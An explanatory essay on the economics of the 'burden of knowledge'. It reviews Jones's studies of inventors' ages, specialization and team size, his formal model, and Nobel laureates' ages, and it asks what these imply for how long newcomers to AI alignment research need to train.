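# The burden of knowledge: how long researchers must train before contributing, and whether AI alignment is different

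## What the burden of knowledge is and why it matters for training

The burden of knowledge is how much a person must learn before they can add to a field. Economists who write about it suspect that it grows as a field advances, so that each generation of researchers has to study for longer, specialize more narrowly, or both. If they are right, modern scientists train for a long time partly because earlier scientists discovered so much.

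The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) based the argument of *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* on two observations. The first is that a command of a subject such as organic chemistry can't be handed over the way a machine can. Everyone is born knowing none of it and learns at a limited rate, so training takes up a good part of a life. The second is that knowledge accumulates. In 1676 Isaac Newton wrote to Robert Hooke that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, a line people usually quote to mean that old discoveries make new ones possible. Jones added that before standing on those shoulders "one must first climb up their backs", and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows.

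The knowledge frontier is the edge of what people in a field know, where new contributions happen. A field's depth of knowledge is the amount of prior work the frontier builds on. A person's breadth of expertise is the share of that work they master, and a person with low breadth is a specialist.

An example with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose the knowledge needed to reach a field's frontier would take one person ten years to learn, and newcomers study for five. Each masters half, so two people with complementary training can cover the whole. A few decades later, the field holds twenty years' worth of material, and newcomers have responded by studying for eight. They have trained longer than their teachers did, but each masters only two-fifths of the field, so a project that draws on all of it needs three people.

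The idea is testable because it predicts that researchers will study for longer yet have narrower expertise. If the amount they had to learn to reach the frontier stayed the same, longer study should make them broader. Jones argued that longer study with narrower expertise is difficult to explain unless that amount has grown, and he looked for this pattern in the records of American inventors.

He illustrated the need for teams with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and worked on the design with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did, and the microprocessor could not be built until he joined. An engineer with broader knowledge might have managed alone, but acquiring that knowledge would have taken years, leaving less time to invent. A specialist, however, is worse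 at judging whether an idea will work outside the specialty, and must find colleagues to help finish developing it.

The burden of knowledge depends on how much earlier work a newcomer still needs to learn, not on how much exists, so it can shrink even as a field grows. A student today learns calculus from a textbook without reading Newton's own papers. Jones allowed that a scientific revolution could simplify a field and reduce the burden on everyone who entered it afterwards. Better teaching could do the same, although he thought that human physiology probably limits how fast anyone can learn.

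The essay *against the burden of knowledge* disputes this idea, which it describes as one of the most common arguments that new ideas are getting harder to find. It points out that research could yield less for the money for other reasons: scientific institutions may waste their extra resources, or it may have become harder to turn ideas into products. People who design training need to know why newcomers start late. If the reason is that there is so much to learn, a shorter course will leave them unprepared, but if institutions are keeping them waiting, it would lose little.

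### What counts as a first contribution

To find out whether researchers start contributing later than they used to, we have to choose which event counts as the start. Imagine a biologist who is the sixth of nine authors on a paper at 24, receives her doctorate at 29, files a patent with two colleagues at 32, wins her first grant in her own name at 40, and at 43 does the work that earns her a prize two decades later. Any of these five events could mark the end of her training, and the first and last are nineteen years apart.

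Her paper at 24 shows that she could do useful laboratory work, but it is little evidence of whether she could have chosen the experiment. An independent contribution is new work whose question and method the researcher chose. A first paper written under a supervisor usually doesn't qualify, and the first independent contribution may come much later.

Jones used the age at which inventors first appear on a patent as a stand-in for the end of their education. A first patent records an outcome rather than a formal milestone, although an invention may take years to develop after the inventor finishes studying, so the measure could include working time as well as learning time. Jones checked this by looking at the gaps between each inventor's successive patents, which were short and did not lengthen over the years. This eases the concern about timing, but the measure doesn't show who led the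 work on a team, and it leaves out the many researchers who never patent anything.

The date of a doctorate is easy to find but harder to interpret. As Jones noted, the degree itself requires original research, so researchers start contributing well before they receive it. Universities and funders also affect how long students stay. The age at which people received doctorates in the United States rose across all the major fields between 1967 and 1986 because programmes grew longer. Longer programmes are consistent with a growing burden of knowledge, but they are equally consistent with professors wanting to keep skilled, inexpensive staff.

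Winning a grant in one's own name comes closer to independence, because a committee has trusted the applicant to choose a problem and run the work. But the committee's budget and the number of competing applicants also affect when someone wins a first grant, regardless of what they know.

Work that later wins a prize is certainly a contribution, and usually an important one. Its drawbacks are that it marks a high point where one wanted a beginning, that it covers a tiny and peculiar group of people, and that nobody can identify it until long afterwards. (The relevant age is the age at which the laureate did the work. The age at the ceremony also depends on how slowly committees act.)

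These measures differ most for people who spend years doing good work under someone else's direction. If the age at first paper held steady in some field while the age at first grant rose, newcomers would be starting research as early as before but waiting longer to lead it. Having more to learn would not easily explain the longer wait, since they evidently knew enough to publish.

### What a doctorate trains, and how a short apprenticeship differs

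A research doctorate is several years of supervised research, ending in a thesis that senior researchers examine. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, it typically takes four to six years. Students spend part of that time learning facts, through courses and reading, and part learning techniques, such as how to run an experiment so that the result is informative, write a proof, or find a bug. These facts and techniques are the burden of knowledge in its plainest sense.

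Students are also supposed to acquire research judgement, which researchers often call taste. It is the ability to choose problems and next steps that are worth the time. Students learn it mainly by making such choices and seeing how they turn out, which is slow because they may need half a year to discover that a problem was a bad choice. They get this practice during the long stretches with little supervision that many doctoral students find miserable.

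Finally, a doctorate provides a credential, so strangers can tell that the holder has completed original research and that competent people checked it.

Employers in AI safety value research judgement highly. MATS, which runs research fellowships in the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report describes taste as perhaps the most essential of the skills that candidates lack, and the most elusive. The report defines taste as the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. It is unclear whether taste takes longer to learn in a deeper field. A field with few settled problems may demand more of it, because researchers have no standard list of questions to work through.

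A short apprenticeship is supervised research training that lasts from a few months to about two years and leads to no degree. The website cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists many that are open to people outside the usual academic and company pipelines. It includes only programmes that are currently running, have a defined cohort, curriculum or mentorship, and either cover participants' costs or charge them nothing. Most state that applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. However, the AI company Anthropic's paid residency, which lasts six weeks to six months, is for established technical leaders.

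An apprentice with three months saves time by reading only what the project requires instead of surveying the field. The mentor often supplies the question, or at least narrows it down, so the apprentice relies on the mentor's judgement about what to study. The apprentice leaves with the mentor's opinion instead of a degree, and in this small field that opinion can matter a good deal. The people MATS interviewed gave real weight to assessments from safety researchers they knew, but very little to ordinary academic references, because they thought every professor calls his or her students brilliant.

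In the same interviews, several organizations said they wanted to watch candidates for longer, because three-month projects are often too short to separate researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and 23 conversations cannot establish how common the problem is. Still, the complaint comes from people who hire the graduates, and it concerns independent work, the part of a doctorate that a short programme has least time for.

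Comparing the two by length alone can mislead. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, reports that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year. That time came on top of a degree or a career in something like mathematics or software, and if the earlier study was necessary, it should count as part of their training.

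### AI alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train models, test them for unwanted behaviour such as deception, and try to work out how a model reached an answer by examining its internal workings (interpretability). A smaller group works on theory, proving theorems about how future systems might behave. Alignment is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security and robustness in unfamiliar conditions. Most counts of researchers are for AI safety as a whole.

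AI alignment is a young field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to worry about the problem, was founded in 2000, but the field grew slowly until about 2020. Of 70 organizations and research groups that had worked on technical AI safety by September 2025, roughly four in five began in 2020 or later. Those still active that month had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, compared with about 300 in the whole technical field in 2022. Nearly 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. If the technical field has kept growing at its long-run rate of 21 per cent a year, it has a little under 800 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2026.

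These figures are rough, and the technical one is probably too low. It is based largely on organizations' websites, and it leaves out many Chinese groups and university researchers who do relevant work without the safety label. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a staff member estimated there were about eighteen. Still, the order of magnitude seems right. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people focused on making the technology safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

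Jobs in the field fall into two broad kinds that require very different training. A research lead chooses the problems and directs a line of research, while a research contributor carries out experiments or proofs within a direction someone else has set. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction, in which leads propose projects and manage the team and contributors focus on doing the research. In experimental work, a contributor needs above all to program well. Google DeepMind's safety researchers once offered a rough test for aspiring research engineers, saying that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth an interview. There is no comparable test for leads, who need research judgement more than programming speed. People do move between the roles, and at some large companies the boundary has blurred.

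MATS had proposed a similar division in 2024 and used it in later interviews. "Iterators" run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and "Connectors" create new agendas. In late 2025, technical organizations still mostly wanted Iterators. But a majority of those interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily experimental work. If they are right, the Iterator role, which newcomers can learn fastest, will be in demand for less time than the Connector role.

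Alignment has little prior research to learn, so a simple reading of the burden of knowledge implies that newcomers should be able to contribute quickly. But they need programming, linear algebra, probability and a working knowledge of how developers build neural networks, which are all established subjects. They may also have fewer people to learn judgement from, because a new field has few veterans. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS named the shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors as a major bottleneck. The careers of inventors, physicists, mathematicians and physicians, who have trained for different lengths of time under different loads of prior knowledge, offer some evidence on whether a young field needs less training or only a different kind.

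## American inventors, 1975 to 1999: six facts and a model

Jones tested the idea in a 2009 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*. He used American patents to ask whether inventors had come to train for longer, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams, and whether inventors in deep fields differ in the same ways from those in shallow ones. Five of his six findings fit a simple reading of the burden of knowledge. The exception, and the most important result for anyone hoping that a young field needs less training, is that inventors make their first invention at about the same age in nearly every field, however much prior work the field has.

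### Finding the inventors and their ages

Jones started with a database built by the economists Bronwyn Hall, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg. It covers every utility patent (a patent on a new device, substance or process) that the US patent office granted between 1963 and 1999. For the 2.1 million patents from 1975 onwards, it also lists the inventors' names and addresses and the earlier patents each one cites. Jones treated two patents as the work of one person if the last name, first name and middle initial matched. This gave him a career history for each inventor, though the matching must sometimes have merged different people who shared a name.

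Patents do not record the inventor's age, so Jones wrote a program that looked up inventors' names and zip codes on AnyBirthday.com, a website that held birth dates for 135 million Americans. Of the 224,152 inventors with a zip code on file, 56,281 had exactly one match. They made up 7.5 per cent of all inventors with an American address.

The matched inventors are not a random sample. Patents included a zip code only if the inventors still owned the rights when the patent was granted. Most inventors are employees whose contracts give those rights to the company, so the sample leans towards people who had worked for themselves at least once. About 98 per cent of the patents that produced a match still belonged to their inventors, compared with 22 per cent of all American patents. Jones's chance of finding a birth date also depended partly on where the inventor lived, because the website probably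 drew on driving-licence records, which some states released more freely than others.

These people had kept the rights to about 27 per cent of their other patents, close to the national figure, which gave Jones some reassurance that most of them were not lone hobbyists. Adjusting for ownership also made little difference to his results on age.

The age results rest on only 6,541 of the 56,000 people. The records of inventors' names begin in 1975, so an engineer of 50 who first appears in 1976 may have held patents since the 1950s. Jones therefore counted only people who first appeared in 1985 or later, when they were between 25 and 35. Someone who was 30 in 1985 was 20 when the records began, and is unlikely to have patented anything before then.

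Jones's age sample also excluded everyone who started at 36 or later. Brandeis University's *The Age of Invention* reports that 22 per cent of first-time filers in a much larger set of American inventors were over 50. Caviggioli (2026), in *Independent inventors in Italy*, studied 23,617 Italians who had filed at least one patent without a company behind them, so they are fairly similar to the people in Jones's sample. Their average age at first patent was 43, and about three-quarters of those who filed only one patent were 34 or older at the time. Jones's sample may therefore represent early starters but not the typical independent inventor.

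### Changes over time

Within the window, the average age at first invention was 31.0 and rose by 0.66 years per decade, or about eleven months between 1985 and 1999. Jones found a rise in all six broad groups of technology and in 29 of 36 narrower categories, but none among people who started after 35. The trend is small compared with the variation in age between individuals, of which the year of application explains less than one per cent.

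Part of the shift may come from the changing age of the population rather than from training. American births fell steeply after the early 1960s, so the country had more 25-year-olds than 35-year-olds in 1985, but more 35-year-olds in 1999. That alone would raise the average age of newcomers within a fixed age range. Jones's regressions adjust for field, ownership and team size, but not for this change.

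The growth of teams is much harder to dispute. The average patent listed 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 by the end of the period, an increase of 35 per cent. Team size rose in all 36 categories and for every type of patent owner, from companies to governments. These figures include foreign inventors with American patents, but the increase was steeper among inventors living in the United States.

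Jones measured specialization by how often inventors changed field from one patent to the next, assuming that specialists find it harder to move. He used only patents with a single inventor, because a specialist in a team can appear to change field by joining colleagues who know the new one.

Jones also had to account for the records ending in 1999. An inventor who patented something in 1975 had 24 years to file again, while one who did so in 1997 had two. People change field more often after a long gap, so the later inventors would have looked more specialized because Jones could not see their later patents. He therefore compared only pairs of patents filed within three years of each other, each granted within three years of filing, which limited the comparison to the years 1975 to 1993. On average, solo inventors moved between the patent office's 414 classes 53.5 per cent of the time. This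 rate fell by about 6 per cent, or a little over three percentage points, per decade, and it fell in 34 of the 36 categories.

The same combination appears in economics publications. Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, studied 45 years of economics articles and found that researchers' age at first publication rose. First articles also cited more earlier work and had more authors over time, and economists became less likely to change field.

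Jones accepted that each of these trends could have another cause. Cheaper travel and communication, for instance, would encourage larger teams, and people who can easily find collaborators can specialize more narrowly. His argument depends on longer study and narrower expertise appearing together, and it works only if inventors get their first patent later because they are learning more. If institutions were merely making them wait, easier collaboration could explain the larger teams and narrower expertise without any increase in the depth of inventors' knowledge.

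The age trend looks less general in more recent data. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, used people-search websites to collect ages for about 1.5 million American inventors with patents granted between 1976 and 2018. Among inventors with more than one patent, the age at first patent was lower in the most recent decade than in the one before. They suggested that the patent office might have become less demanding, or that larger teams were putting junior people's names on patents sooner.

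The trend in Sweden was similar. Ejermo and Jung (2012), in *Demographic patterns and trends in patenting*, linked European patents to the national population register and identified about four-fifths of Swedish inventors, without needing a window. The average age of inventors rose to 46.3 in 1996 and then fell to 43.4 by 2007, while the share with doctorates rose from 14 per cent in 1985 to 29 per cent in 2007. These ages cover all inventors, but first-time inventors became younger too. In Caviggioli's comparison of earlier studies, the average age at first patent in Sweden was between 43 and 45 until 1997 and 40.4 in 2007.

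In the published version of the Swedish study, Jung and Ejermo (2014) reported, to their surprise, that the average age had fallen in every area of technology. They offered three explanations: the burden of continually renewing knowledge, new technological opportunities, and a greater general tendency to patent.

Among the Italian independents, however, the age at first patent rose between 1994 and 2017. The studies may disagree because independent inventors rarely have a large team to put them on a patent early. If so, Jones's sample of people who had mostly patented on their own account may show more clearly than data on company employees how long it takes to become a capable inventor. Alternatively, the independents may differ in some unrelated way, such as taking up invention as a hobby in middle age.

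### Deep and shallow fields

Jones estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back through the records. He compared patents only with others from the same year, because these citation trees grew quickly as the records covered more years.

Patents with larger trees had larger teams. Among patents with the largest trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size went with roughly one more inventor. The average drug patent had 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for the average amusement device patent. Jones found that larger teams cited slightly fewer patents directly, so heavier citing doesn't explain their larger trees.

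Solo inventors working in deeper areas were also less likely to change field, but only by one or two percentage points for each standard deviation of depth. Jones put less weight on this result in the 2005 version of the paper. The trees contain mainly recent patents, so a large tree may indicate an area where invention has lately been easy, and inventors have good reason to stay there whether or not they are specialists.

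The average age at first invention hardly varied across fields. Using an age window of 23 to 33, which gives a lower average than the window of 25 to 35, Jones found that it was between 29 and 30 in 31 of the 36 categories. It was similar for organic compounds, information storage and furniture. The lowest average was 28.8, and the highest, in a category with only twelve people, was 31.1. An increase of one standard deviation in depth raised the age at first invention by at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

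This is again less impressive than it sounds, because the window excludes anyone under 23 or over 33. The averages therefore cannot differ by much. A field where half the inventors started at 40 would look the same as one where none did, as long as the early starters in both fields were similar.

The share of inventors with a doctorate, a more direct measure of training, varies a great deal between fields. According to Ejermo and Jung, 54.8 per cent of Swedish inventors in chemistry had one between 2005 and 2007, compared with 12.6 per cent in mechanical engineering. Total preparation could still be similar across fields if mechanical engineers learn in their first jobs what chemists learn in graduate school. A field without long degrees would then still have long training.

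### The model, step by step

Jones wanted to explain why training would lengthen over time but barely differ between fields at any one time. He treats training as an investment that people weigh against what they could earn elsewhere.

Picture the knowledge beneath a field as a circle with a circumference of 1. For aircraft, the circle would include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. A newcomer picks a field, a starting point on its circle, and a breadth b, the share of the circle to master. In a field of depth D, that means learning an amount bD. The cost of doing so is

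E = (bD)^ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how quickly the cost climbs. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

People with broader knowledge have more to combine, so in the model their ideas arrive at a rate proportional to b^β. A larger β (beta) means a greater benefit from breadth. Jones assumed that β is smaller than ε, so the time needed to learn more eventually outweighs the benefit and people stop learning.

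Crowding reduces the return because people with the same specialty partly duplicate each other's work. Each person's rate of new ideas is proportional to L^(−σ), where L is the number of people and σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1. If σ is one half, quadrupling the number of people halves each person's rate.

It helps to gather everything except breadth and depth into a single number, K. A field has a high K if it offers good opportunities, if its inventions have a large market, or if researchers can expect long careers. It has a low K if it is crowded. A newcomer then chooses b to make the net return as large as possible:

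net return = Kb^β − (bD)^ε

Carrying out a project takes knowledge from the whole circle, so someone who covers only 0.3 of it needs three colleagues with complementary knowledge. Team size is therefore 1/b, rounded up to a whole number, where b is the share of the circle each person covers. Jones assumed that finding colleagues costs nothing and that whoever had the idea keeps the profits.

The model's last assumption is free entry, meaning each person can choose between research in any field and an ordinary job that needs no training. If one field pays better than the rest, newcomers crowd into it and duplicate each other's work until it no longer does. As a result, every field and the ordinary job offer the same lifetime income after training costs.

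To see why this equalizes training, consider where a newcomer stops learning. At the best choice of b, a little more breadth costs exactly as much as it brings in, which works out as

βKb^β = εE

The gross return is therefore εE/β. Subtracting the cost E leaves a net return of E(ε − β)/β, so training costs are always β/(ε − β) times net lifetime income. This ratio doesn't depend on K or D. Entry equalizes net income across fields, so it must equalize training costs too. People in all fields therefore learn the same amount, bD, because breadth and team size adjust to offset the whole difference in depth. In a field twice as deep, each person covers half as much of it.

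This depends on β and ε being the same in every field, which Jones assumed for convenience. If ε is 2 and β is 1, training costs equal net income. If breadth were more valuable in some field and β was 1.5, training costs would be three times net income, so people would train much more. A field where wide knowledge is valuable could therefore have long training even if it were shallow.

The model also implies that a rising age at first invention is not by itself evidence of a growing burden. Training costs are a fixed share of income, so they rise as the economy grows and inventions find larger markets. Jones pointed out in 2005 that this would happen even if depth stayed the same. Whether the extra study makes people broader depends on depth. If ε is 2 and incomes quadruple, people learn twice as much, and they become narrower only if depth has more than doubled. The evidence for a growing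 burden therefore has to come mainly from the decline in switching and the growth of teams.

Narrower people have fewer ideas each, so a growing burden slows the economy. Jones derived the long-run growth rate of productivity as

g = g_L × (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

Here g_L is population growth, χ (chi) measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and δ (delta) measures how quickly depth grows as productivity grows. With σ = ½, χ = 0, β = 1 and ε = 2, if δ is ½, depth grows just slowly enough for breadth to stay constant, and productivity grows at half the population growth rate. If δ is 1, breadth steadily shrinks and productivity grows at a third of the population growth rate. Jones offered this as a reason why productivity growth did not speed up in the twentieth century, although the number of researchers rose enormously.

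### Two fields compared

This example uses Jones's model but is not from his paper, and the numbers are invented. With β = 1 and ε = 2, the net return is Kb − (bD)², which is highest when the breadth b is K/(2D²). Suppose an ordinary job is worth 0.25 over a lifetime.

| Situation | K | Depth D | Breadth b | Training cost | Net return | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep field | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
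| Shallow field, before entry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shallow field, after entry | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Shallow field, shorter time horizon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 4 |

The deep field pays the same as an ordinary job, so nobody has a reason to enter or leave. At first the shallow field pays four times as much. Its researchers find it worthwhile to learn the whole field, so they need no colleagues, and they spend four times as much on training as researchers in the deep field. Newcomers then arrive and duplicate each other's work until K falls to 1, which takes a fourfold increase in the workforce when σ is one half. Researchers in the shallow field now spend 0.25 on training, the same as those in the deep field, but they know half their field instead of a quarter and work in pairs instead of fours.

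In this model, people in a shallow field are broader, but their training is no shorter. A lower K does cut training, as happened when newcomers arrived and the cost fell from 1 to 0.25 while depth stayed the same. K also falls with a shorter time horizon, which means a person has fewer years in which their research can still make a difference. If a shorter horizon halved K from 1 to 0.5, researchers would spend a quarter as much on training, but they would also be narrower and would need teams of four.

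With free entry, the drop in training does not last. When K is 0.5, research in the shallow field returns only 0.0625, well below the ordinary job, so newcomers stay away. Crowding then falls, K rises back to 1, and training returns to its old level. A short horizon in a single field therefore reduces training permanently only if people keep joining despite the lower return. If the horizon shortens for every occupation at once, the ordinary job is worth less too, and training falls everywhere.

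These costs are in money or effort, not years. In the appendix to the 2005 paper, Jones gave a version in which learning more also takes longer and delays the first income. In that version, training time is still equal across fields and still rises as the economy grows.

### Where the assumptions fail

Everyone in the model chooses a career once, at the start of life, and keeps it. Real researchers change fields and take what they know with them. A physicist who enters a new field after ten years of physics only has to learn what the new field adds. The model leaves out such people, though young fields recruit many of them.

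People in the model also care only about lifetime income. Those who join a field because they think its problem is urgent will accept less income, so crowding can continue well past the point where it would deter others. If they would accept a quarter of what an ordinary job pays, K in the shallow field could fall to 0.5 and stay there, and the field would fill with lightly trained specialists. But they may also value the results of research so highly that K is large for them, in which case they would want to train for longer than someone motivated by income.

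Jones solved the model for an economy in long-run balance, where the workforce in every field grows at the same rate as the population. Technical AI safety has been growing much faster. A field like that may still be close to the uncrowded case in the table, where returns are high and the optimal amount of training in the model is large. The basic model is probably misleading here, because it treats training as a one-time expense that takes no time. If returns are high now and will fall as others arrive, each year of study uses up one of the best years for research. The version with study time accounts for that delay, but Jones solved it for a balanced economy too. Starting early could therefore be better in a fast-growing field for reasons unrelated to the field's depth.

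The model also sets no minimum amount of knowledge. When β is 1, a person who has mastered a hundredth of a field has a hundredth as many ideas as someone who has mastered all of it, and can find 99 colleagues at no cost to help carry them out. In practice, prerequisites such as the programming and mathematics that alignment requires make some training necessary, however shallow the field or short the horizon.

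Finally, in the model there are always enough people to complete a team. In a field of several hundred researchers, some parts of the circle may have no expert, and a narrow specialist may wait a long time for a colleague with the missing knowledge. Generalists would then be worth more than they are in the model.

A small, fast-growing field clearly violates the assumptions of long-run balance and permanent careers, and it may well lack complete teams. Whether it violates the assumption about income depends on who joins. The assumption of no minimum is unrealistic in any field. Jones's result is therefore a poor guide to how long newcomers to alignment should train. It is more useful against the argument that their training must be short because the field has little prior work. That conclusion doesn't follow even in Jones's model, which is built around the difficulty of learning.

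### Escapes from a growing burden

Jones described two ways economic growth could continue despite a rising burden of knowledge. One is for opportunities to improve so quickly that even narrow researchers who start late produce enough to sustain growth. He saw little sign of this in the twentieth century, when research effort rose rapidly and productivity growth stayed flat, but he did not rule it out for the future.

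The other is a fall in the burden itself, through a scientific revolution that simplifies a field or through faster teaching. Jones had in mind the revolutions that the historian Thomas Kuhn described, in which a new framework replaces an old one. Because faster teaching could lower the burden, he thought teachers' pay and curriculum design mattered for long-run growth.

Neither a simpler field nor faster teaching would shorten training in his model. If a revolution halved the depth of the deep field in the table, that field would become the same as the shallow one. Newcomers would enter, and the training cost would settle at 0.25 again, with people's knowledge twice as broad as before. If better teaching instead halved the cost of learning any given amount in the shallow field, people would still spend 0.25 on training once entry had restored the balance, but they would master about 71 per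 cent of the field instead of half.

The Swedish records give a rough check on what happens in new fields. Between 2005 and 2007, inventors were youngest on average in microstructures and nanotechnology (37.4) and in computer technology (37.8). Ejermo and Jung saw this as a serious challenge to Jones, and suggested that entirely new technologies may reduce or remove the burden of knowledge. But new industries hire many young people, which lowers the average age even if nobody trains for less time. Inventors in electrical engineering, the broad group that includes computing, were also more likely to have a doctorate than those in mechanical engineering (33 per cent compared with 12.6 per cent), even though they were about four years younger.

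## Nobel laureates and the young physicists of quantum mechanics

Nobel prizes cover a much longer period than the patent records, and they include a case in which much of what was taught in an old field, physics, suddenly became less useful. For a couple of decades, most of the prize-winning work in physics came from people under 40, and a good deal of it from people under 30. Over the whole century, though, laureates did their prize-winning work at later and later ages.

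### Older laureates in three sciences

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) worked out how old 525 laureates were when they did their prize-winning research. They covered the prizes up to 2008 in physics (182 winners), chemistry (153) and medicine (190).

The date of the research isn't always obvious. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, had already dated the work of an overlapping group, relying mainly on the Nobel Foundation's biographies. For three-quarters of them, he found a single year in which the key research succeeded. The others had won for several contributions, so he used the middle year of the period those contributions spanned. Using the first or last year instead barely changed the trend.

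| Average age at prize-winning work | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done before 1905 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| Work done after 1985 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Whole period | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

Average ages differ between fields by at most three years over the whole period, but within every field they rose by more than seven. Physics, which earlier studies had treated as permanently a young person's science, has the lowest average for the whole century but the highest for work done after 1985.

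Jones and Weinberg also compared how much field and period each contribute to the variance in age, which measures how widely the ages are spread around their average. A laureate's field accounts for 2.48 per cent of the variance, while changes over time within each field account for 12.33 per cent, about five times as much. The second figure comes from fitting a separate curve to each field, so it probably includes the fixed differences between fields too. Subtracting them would lower the ratio to about four. Either way, nearly 88 per cent of the variance remains unexplained, because people of very different ages make great discoveries in every field and decade.

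Before 1905, people under 30 did about a fifth of the prize-winning work, and people under 40 did between 60 and 69 per cent, depending on the field. By 2000, people under 30 did almost none of it in physics, chemistry or medicine. The share done by age 40 had fallen to 19 per cent in physics and close to zero in chemistry. Apart from the decline in work by people under 30, medicine showed no substantial trend.

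### Few winners and long waits

The average of 50.3 for recent physics is unreliable. Its standard error is 3.2 years, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 57, and an error that large implies a group of perhaps 8 to 15 laureates. The group is also unusual, since its members did their work after 1985 and had already won the prize by 2008.

Bjørk (2019), in *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, averaged each laureate's age over all the papers cited in the background document that the Nobel Foundation publishes with the award. He thought it too subjective to pick one key work per laureate, particularly for modern winners whose prizes rest on many papers. For prizes since the mid-1990s or later, depending on the field, the averages were 42.0 in physics, 46.5 in chemistry and 45.1 in medicine. The chemistry and medicine averages are close to what Jones and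 Weinberg found, but the physics average is eight years lower, and physics laureates are once again the youngest of the three groups.

The method of dating the work doesn't seem to be the reason. When Bjørk compared the two datasets for physics over the same years, he found no detectable difference. But he grouped laureates by when they won, and his physicists had waited an average of 23.5 years for the prize, so much of their work dates from before 1985. An article by AARP, an American organization for older people, puts the age in physics today at "slightly over 50" and quotes Weinberg, but doesn't specify which laureates the figure covers. The age of physics laureates has clearly risen since the 1920s, but an increase of about five years since 1905 is easier to defend than one of thirteen.

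Long waits also affect who can appear in the data, because the committees do not normally honour the dead. *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* reviews studies in which the average wait grew from 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s. At the average wait, a chemist who made a discovery at 60 had to live to 70 to receive the prize in the 1920s, but to 85 in the 2000s. A chemist who made one at 30 had to reach only 55, even with the longer wait. Longer waits therefore exclude more of the older discoverers, which would make recent laureates look younger at the time of their work. This bias hides some of the rise in the age at which laureates did their work, so it cannot have caused that rise.

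*The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) projected that, if the trend continued, laureates' average age at the award would reach life expectancy by the end of this century. It suggests two opposite explanations for the long waits in physics. Progress may have become harder, or important discoveries may outnumber prizes, so that committees have to consider older work to avoid missing worthy winners. A growing burden of knowledge would fit the first explanation but has nothing to do with the second.

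In medicine, recent Nobel laureates may be older mostly because they wait longer for the prize. Akst's *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* describes an analysis by Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor, who compared the medicine laureates of 1950 to 1982 with those of 1983 to 2015. The later group were 7.6 years older when they won, but had done the research at about the same age.

Nobel committees' preferences could also affect the average age at which laureates did their prize-winning work. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) describes the 1920s and 1960s as decades when a few specialties dominated physics and the choice of winners was more obvious. Theorists won a relatively large number of prizes in the 1960s, while the prizes of 2001 and 2002 went to mainly experimental work, some of it never central to the discipline. Theorists tend to do their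 best work younger, so a committee that turned towards experiments would raise the average age even if scientists' careers developed as before.

The best check on this is Jones's data on 286 great inventors, whom he took from two almanacs of technology rather than from a list of prizewinners. The almanacs list the notable advances of each year, and the inventors include Frank Whittle, who developed the jet engine, and Steve Wozniak, who built an early personal computer. Only 7 per cent of the people in Jones's data were both laureates and great inventors, yet the average age rose at similar rates, by 5.8 years per century for laureates and 4.9 for inventors. Jones and Weinberg also found the same swings in physics when they used sources other than the Nobel prize.

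Shoba (2026) reported in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* that the October 2026 prizes went to work two to four decades old. Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel, who shared the medicine prize with Karl Deisseroth, found proteins in algae that let researchers switch nerve cells on with light. They were in their late forties when they published the first of these proteins in 2002. Deisseroth is about seventeen years younger. The physics prize went to Francis Halzen for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory at the South Pole and the particles it detected. This prize illustrates Bjørk's complaint, since one could date the achievement from the idea, the construction or the detection.

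### A later start or an older population

Scientists may make discoveries later because their careers develop more slowly, or simply because there are more older scientists. Jones separated the two with a short formula. The probability that a given discovery comes from someone of age a is

Pr(a) = p(a)x(a) / Σ p(a)x(a)

where p(a) is the share of the population that is that age, x(a) is how productive people of that age are on average, and the sum runs over all ages. Suppose that all researchers are either 30 or 50 and equally productive. If 60 per cent of them are 30, the average age at discovery is 38. If the population ages until only 40 per cent are 30, the average rises to 42, although nobody's career has changed.

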